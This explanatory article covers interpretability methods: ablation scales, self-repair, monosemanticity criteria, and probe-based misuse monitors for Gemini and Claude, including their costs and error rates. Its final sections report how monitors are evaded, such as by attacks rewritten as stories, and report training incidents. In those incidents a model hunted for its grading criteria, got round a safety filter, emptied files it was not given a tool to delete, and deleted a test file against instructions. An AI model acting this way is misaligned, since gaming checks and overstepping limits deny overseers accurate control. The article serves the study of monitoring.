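Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. Suppose a node has the value 8 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. The midpoint is 5, and each value is 3 away from it. If v is the value that the researcher gives the node while the model reads the true statement, then

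λ = (v − 5) ÷ 3

| Intervention | Value | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| Average over a dataset, here 6 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Patching from the false statement | 2 | −1 |
| Setting to zero | 0 | −1.67 |
| Steering to −4 | −4 | −3 |

At λ = 0, the node no longer distinguishes true from false. Setting the node to zero pushes it further than the false statement would, so zero is not a neutral choice here. Setting it to its average leaves a third of the signal in place. Two researchers who both say they removed the node may therefore have run quite different experiments.

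Any large enough disturbance to a network can damage its output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) therefore compares ablation with changes of the same size, in the same place, that are unrelated to what the ablated part computed. If those changes do as much harm, the ablation reveals nothing specific about that part's computation.

Huang and colleagues used patching to test OpenAI's descriptions of neurons. If a set of neurons carries the year, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into the model as it reads "The year after 2023 is" should make it answer "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random ones. Neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words did much better, but the researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron could change the model's behaviour.

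Single neurons can matter more than that suggests. When Ahmad and colleagues asked four newer models whether statements were true, patching one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct removed 53% of the model's preference for the right answer. The right answer still scored higher on average, so a test that counted only changed answers could easily have missed this effect.

### Why removing a node may change very little

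If ablation has no effect, the node may be unimportant, or other parts of the network may do the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a language model increased the effect of another. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), which had been suggested as a cause.

Researchers can estimate how much the rest of the network compensates when they ablate a component. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head adds 0.5 directly to the score of the correct token. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, so later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3.

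Ahmad and colleagues argue that these later parts were already opposing the removed part, rather than switching on in response to the damage. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 2, and removing the first neuron's signal also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2, half of what the first neuron supplied. The researchers call the second neuron a counterweight.

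If they are right, a later neuron's contribution should change in a straight line as the signal weakens:

E(λ) = own + γλ

γ is negative for a counterweight, and "own" is the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on the first neuron. In the example, own is 0 and γ is −2. A neuron that switched on only after damage would show a bend instead of a straight line. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably to the change, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well.

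This is good evidence for counterweights on true-or-false questions, though the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth. It doesn't rule out ordinary duplication, in which two nodes do the same job and either is enough. With either counterweights or duplication, a small effect from ablating one node is weak evidence that the node is unimportant. Ablating likely substitutes together is a better test, as is measuring the effect on the relevant outputs separately. For example, ablating a node for dogs may greatly change a network's accuracy on photographs of dogs but hardly change its overall accuracy.

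### Networks trained to have less selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation because of this problem with duplicates. They asked whether image classifiers need neurons that prefer one class of image. For each channel, they compared the average activation on its favourite class with the average on the others:

selectivity = (favourite − others) ÷ (favourite + others)

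A channel that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The researchers added this measure to the training objective to reward or penalise selectivity.

Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. A ResNet20 trained on another set, CIFAR10, lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity made the networks clearly worse. Penalising selectivity didn't seem to just move it into combinations of neurons, because the most selective combinations the researchers could find became less selective too.

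In a summary, *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), Facebook AI asks whether easy-to-interpret neurons drive a network, like a car's engine, or are a by-product, like its exhaust. The experiment shows that a network can classify images well with few of these neurons. But an ordinary network has learned with them and may still rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos also measured only one kind of readability, class selectivity. A neuron for floppy ears responds to many breeds of dog, so it could have low class selectivity and still be easy to interpret.

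### What "monosemantic" can mean

Researchers often call a node monosemantic if it has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies five criteria behind the word and argues that a node can meet one while failing another. Each supports a different claim:

| Criterion | How to test it | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs that activate the node belong together | Examples from its whole range | The node may respond to whatever they share |
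| It reliably detects one concept | Precision and recall | The node responds to X on inputs like those tested |
| A short description fits it | Predictions on new inputs, compared with a baseline | People can predict the node from the description |
| It has one causal role | Patching, with ablation as support | The network uses the node for X |
| It can't be split into smaller parts | Comparing explanations before and after splitting | The node is a suitable unit at this level of detail |

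The Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer does badly on the first two criteria but well on the fourth. A node that is active for every beagle and nothing else meets the first three, even if no later node uses it.

The measures differ just as much. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's strongest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all features, so responses of 6, 2 and 0 give 0.75. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures how much a description improves predictions over an uninformed guess. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) examines whether a unit's activity reliably goes with one pattern of meaning, and warns that even a well-defined unit may draw distinctions that don't match human categories.

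*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* defines a node as monosemantic if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or properties that make a node easier for people to understand.

This definition is useful for explaining why a network classified a photograph as a beagle. To find beagles in a photo collection, a node only needs high precision and recall, whether or not the network uses that node.

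## Watching nodes while a model is in use

A running monitor applies a tested reading to every conversation with the model. Getting the activations takes no extra computation, because the model already produces them. The developer has to turn thousands of values per conversation into one score, then decide how high that score must be to trigger an action and what that action should be.

### Training a linear probe

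The usual tool is a linear probe, a direction whose weights come from training on labelled examples. If x is the activation at one token, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe computes a score s and turns it into a probability p:

s = w·x + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a layer has two nodes with the values (2, 1), the weights w are (1.5, −0.5) and b is −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe gives a probability p of 82% that the text is harmful. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for harmful text and −log(1 − p) for harmless text. Here the penalty is 0.20 if the text is harmful and 1.70 if it isn't.

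A developer can choose a layer by training one probe per layer and keeping the one that does best on new examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a single layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave their probe activations from every layer, and it did worse when they used fewer. They estimate that even an all-layer probe takes little compute, about 377,000 operations per token on Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B.

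Training labels usually apply to whole conversations, but a monitor that can interrupt a reply has to score it token by token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe's score towards 50% on the shared opening, because half of the labels there are "harmful". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores, so a harmless opening has little effect on training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time. Each change reduced the number of attacks that got past the probe, and using both reduced it most.

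### Combining the scores of many tokens

Suppose harmless tokens score −2 and harmful ones score 4. The table compares four ways of combining the scores for a short text with ten harmful tokens in a row, a long text with the same ten, and a long harmless text in which one token scores 4 by accident.

| Method | 20 tokens, 10 harmful | 1,000 tokens, 10 harmful | 1,000 tokens, 1 accident |
|---|---|---|---|
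| Mean of all tokens | 1 | −1.94 | −1.99 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest point of a moving average | About 4 | About 4 | 1 |
| Highest mean of any ten tokens in a row | 4 | 4 | −1.4 |

Averaging the scores of all tokens makes a monitor simple to train and limits the effect of stray high scores, but in a long text it also dilutes the scores from a harmful passage. Using the highest token score avoids this problem, but a single stray high score can then cause a false alarm, which becomes more likely as the text gets longer. If one harmless token in a million gets a stray high score, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one.

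The moving average in the third row gives half its weight to the newest token:

m(t) = 0.5 × s(t) + 0.5 × m(t − 1)

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained with a 16-token window but used a moving average in operation because it requires storing only one number between tokens. A ten-token window is less affected by chance variation but requires storing the last ten scores.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. In simplified form, its score is

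sum of e^(q·x) × (v·x) ÷ sum of e^(q·x)

Here v scores each token, as w did, and q sets the token's weight. If q·x is 5 for ten harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts 148 times as much as any other token. The ten harmful tokens then have 60% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but less than 0.2% in one of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues avoided this dilution by computing the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeping the highest result.

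Another option is to append a question asking whether the text is harmful, and probe only the last token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that this did about as well as a moving average. It takes more compute, because the model has to process the added question.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. This share is low, even though the monitor is quite accurate, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one.

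Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it ends the conversation, the developer cuts off about 11 innocent users for every harmful conversation it stops. If it only sends the conversation to a slower and more accurate classifier, most of those users never notice. Suppose the second classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

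| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict probe alone (90% caught, 0.1% wrongly flagged) | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Strict probe, then second check | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Loose probe (98% caught, 5% wrongly flagged), then second check | 88 | 500 | 15% |

The second check removes nearly all the strict probe's false alarms, but it also removes nine harmful conversations. A looser probe recovers most of those nine but produces more false alarms and leaves about 50,000 conversations to check.

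The figures in the table depend on the two stages making unrelated mistakes. But if the probe wrongly flags a harmless conversation about vaccines, the second classifier may well flag it too. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 10% of what the strict probe sent it, instead of 1%, there would be 100 false alarms, and only 45% of all alarms would be right. Two monitors that make different mistakes are therefore more useful together than two that are accurate but make the same ones.

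The average cost per conversation is

total = first stage + f × second stage

where f is the share of harmless conversations that the first stage passes on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use illustrative costs of 0.1% of the main model's for a probe and 25% for a large separate classifier. With an f of 5%, the total is 0.1% + 1.25% = 1.35%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything. They also point out a weakness, which is that an attacker who fools the probe never faces the second classifier at all.

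Choosing the threshold means judging which mistakes are worse. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests about security. One percentage point of ordinary false alarms therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, 10,000 false alarms count as much as ten missed attacks, or 1,000 for each attack. A developer worried about biological weapons might accept far more false alarms to catch each attack.

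### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, not Gemini's reply. The training examples were short prompts and conversations of several turns. The tests also included harmless and harmful prompts with whole code repositories added, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For comparison, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify each prompt.

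| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

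The mean and the ordinary attention probe fail on long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. The moving average catches them but raises too many false alarms, flagging 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The windowed probe is a reasonable compromise. Its overall weighted error was 2.6%, close to Flash's 2.0%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Changing how a probe combined the scores usually helped much more than training it from 100 random starts and keeping the best.

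Even 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms in a million harmless prompts, so the researchers also tried using two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide.

Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. The rates above come from test sets and don't measure how often the deployed probes are right.

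### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic's first system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used separate language models as classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and that the new one adds about 1%.

In the new system, a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier examines the exchange as well, and the two scores are combined:

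final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues kept the probe's score in the final decision, alongside the classifier's, because a probe and a classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did. On a set of recorded attacks, the combination did better than either one alone.

The system ran on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor records its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, at least 400 of those 500 flags would be wrong.

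The researchers compare the 0.05% with a refusal rate of 0.38% reported for the original system. The difference is smaller in their own comparison of systems, where the rate was 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for a two-stage system without probes. The probe's main contribution is therefore to reduce computation, to about an eighth of what that two-stage system needs. It also held up well against people paid to break it, who found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. No single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

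In February 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was deploying probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag possible misuse in real time, and that it would be able to block traffic it identifies as malicious. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) quotes the company's warning that blocking "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

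### Monitoring the model's own conduct

Misuse probes check for harmful requests. Anthropic has also used learned features to look for bad conduct by the model itself, and reports the results in the system cards it publishes with new models.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an audit done before release, rather than monitoring during use. The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and found that features for fake or fictional content had become more active on tests of misconduct. When they suppressed some of these features and related directions, the share of misaligned actions in one set of 100 test prompts rose from zero to at most 8 or 9%. Suppressing random features had no such effect.

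This suggests that the features influence behaviour, but they would be a poor way to detect misaligned replies. In 1,000 replies from the earlier version, they only weakly predicted which of the replies that didn't mention a test would be misaligned. A node can affect behaviour without predicting it well, because many other nodes also affect that behaviour. Anthropic concluded that developers need more realistic tests.

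For Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, Anthropic monitored transcripts from training on a large scale:

1. The researchers chose features for deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and other concepts, from an autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. They regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value.
3. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% for the feature, judged against a reference set.
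4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers dropped groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. People read the most worrying groups.

The sorting is necessary because a top-1% rule produces alarms even if nothing is wrong. With 50 unrelated features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold on at least one feature. The rule sets how often alarms occur but doesn't ensure that they are correct. Anthropic's description of the method gives no error rates or costs.

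One alarm came from a feature for "strategic manipulation", which was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score, which it eventually found. In another case, a feature for guilt was active while the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete. The tool was missing because of a bug in the training task. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never used the features' activity directly as a training signal.

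Such an alarm doesn't establish intent. In a separate investigation, the model wrote a workaround after a safety filter blocked it from writing a dangerous setting into a script. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, but a verbalizer's descriptions of the same activity presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as registering the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

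### How monitors fail

**Unfamiliar inputs.** Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much, and the probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks, where the harmful purpose emerges gradually. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the windowed probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

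A monitor may also be tested on situations that the model processes differently from real ones. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", which fits evidence from natural language autoencoders about other Claude models. Error rates measured on staged misconduct may therefore not hold for real misconduct.

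**Correlated cues.** A probe may learn only to detect biology if its harmful training examples are questions about biology and its harmless ones are recipes and emails, just as a direction for cats can also pick up sofas. This may be why Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The remedy is to train on harmless examples that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous security breach happened. Gemini's probes were trained on such examples, but the windowed probe still flagged 6.7% of new ones, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts.

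A monitor that uses an autoencoder's features can flag a concept only if the autoencoder has learned a feature for it. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. A verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no active feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

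**Retraining.** A probe's weights fit one version of a model. Suppose retraining rotated the two-node layer in the first example by 90 degrees, so that the same text now gives (−1, 2) instead of (2, 1). The old probe's score would be −3.5, and its estimate would fall from 82% to 3%. Real updates are unlikely to be so drastic, but smaller changes could weaken a monitor without anyone noticing. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic checked that its autoencoder rebuilt activations from other versions about as well and with about as few active features. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that each feature still responds to the same thing. A more direct check is to rerun the monitor on a fixed set of labelled conversations after every update. If its error rates have changed, the probe can be retrained.

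If training rewards a model for keeping a monitored signal low, the signal may weaken while the behaviour it used to indicate continues.
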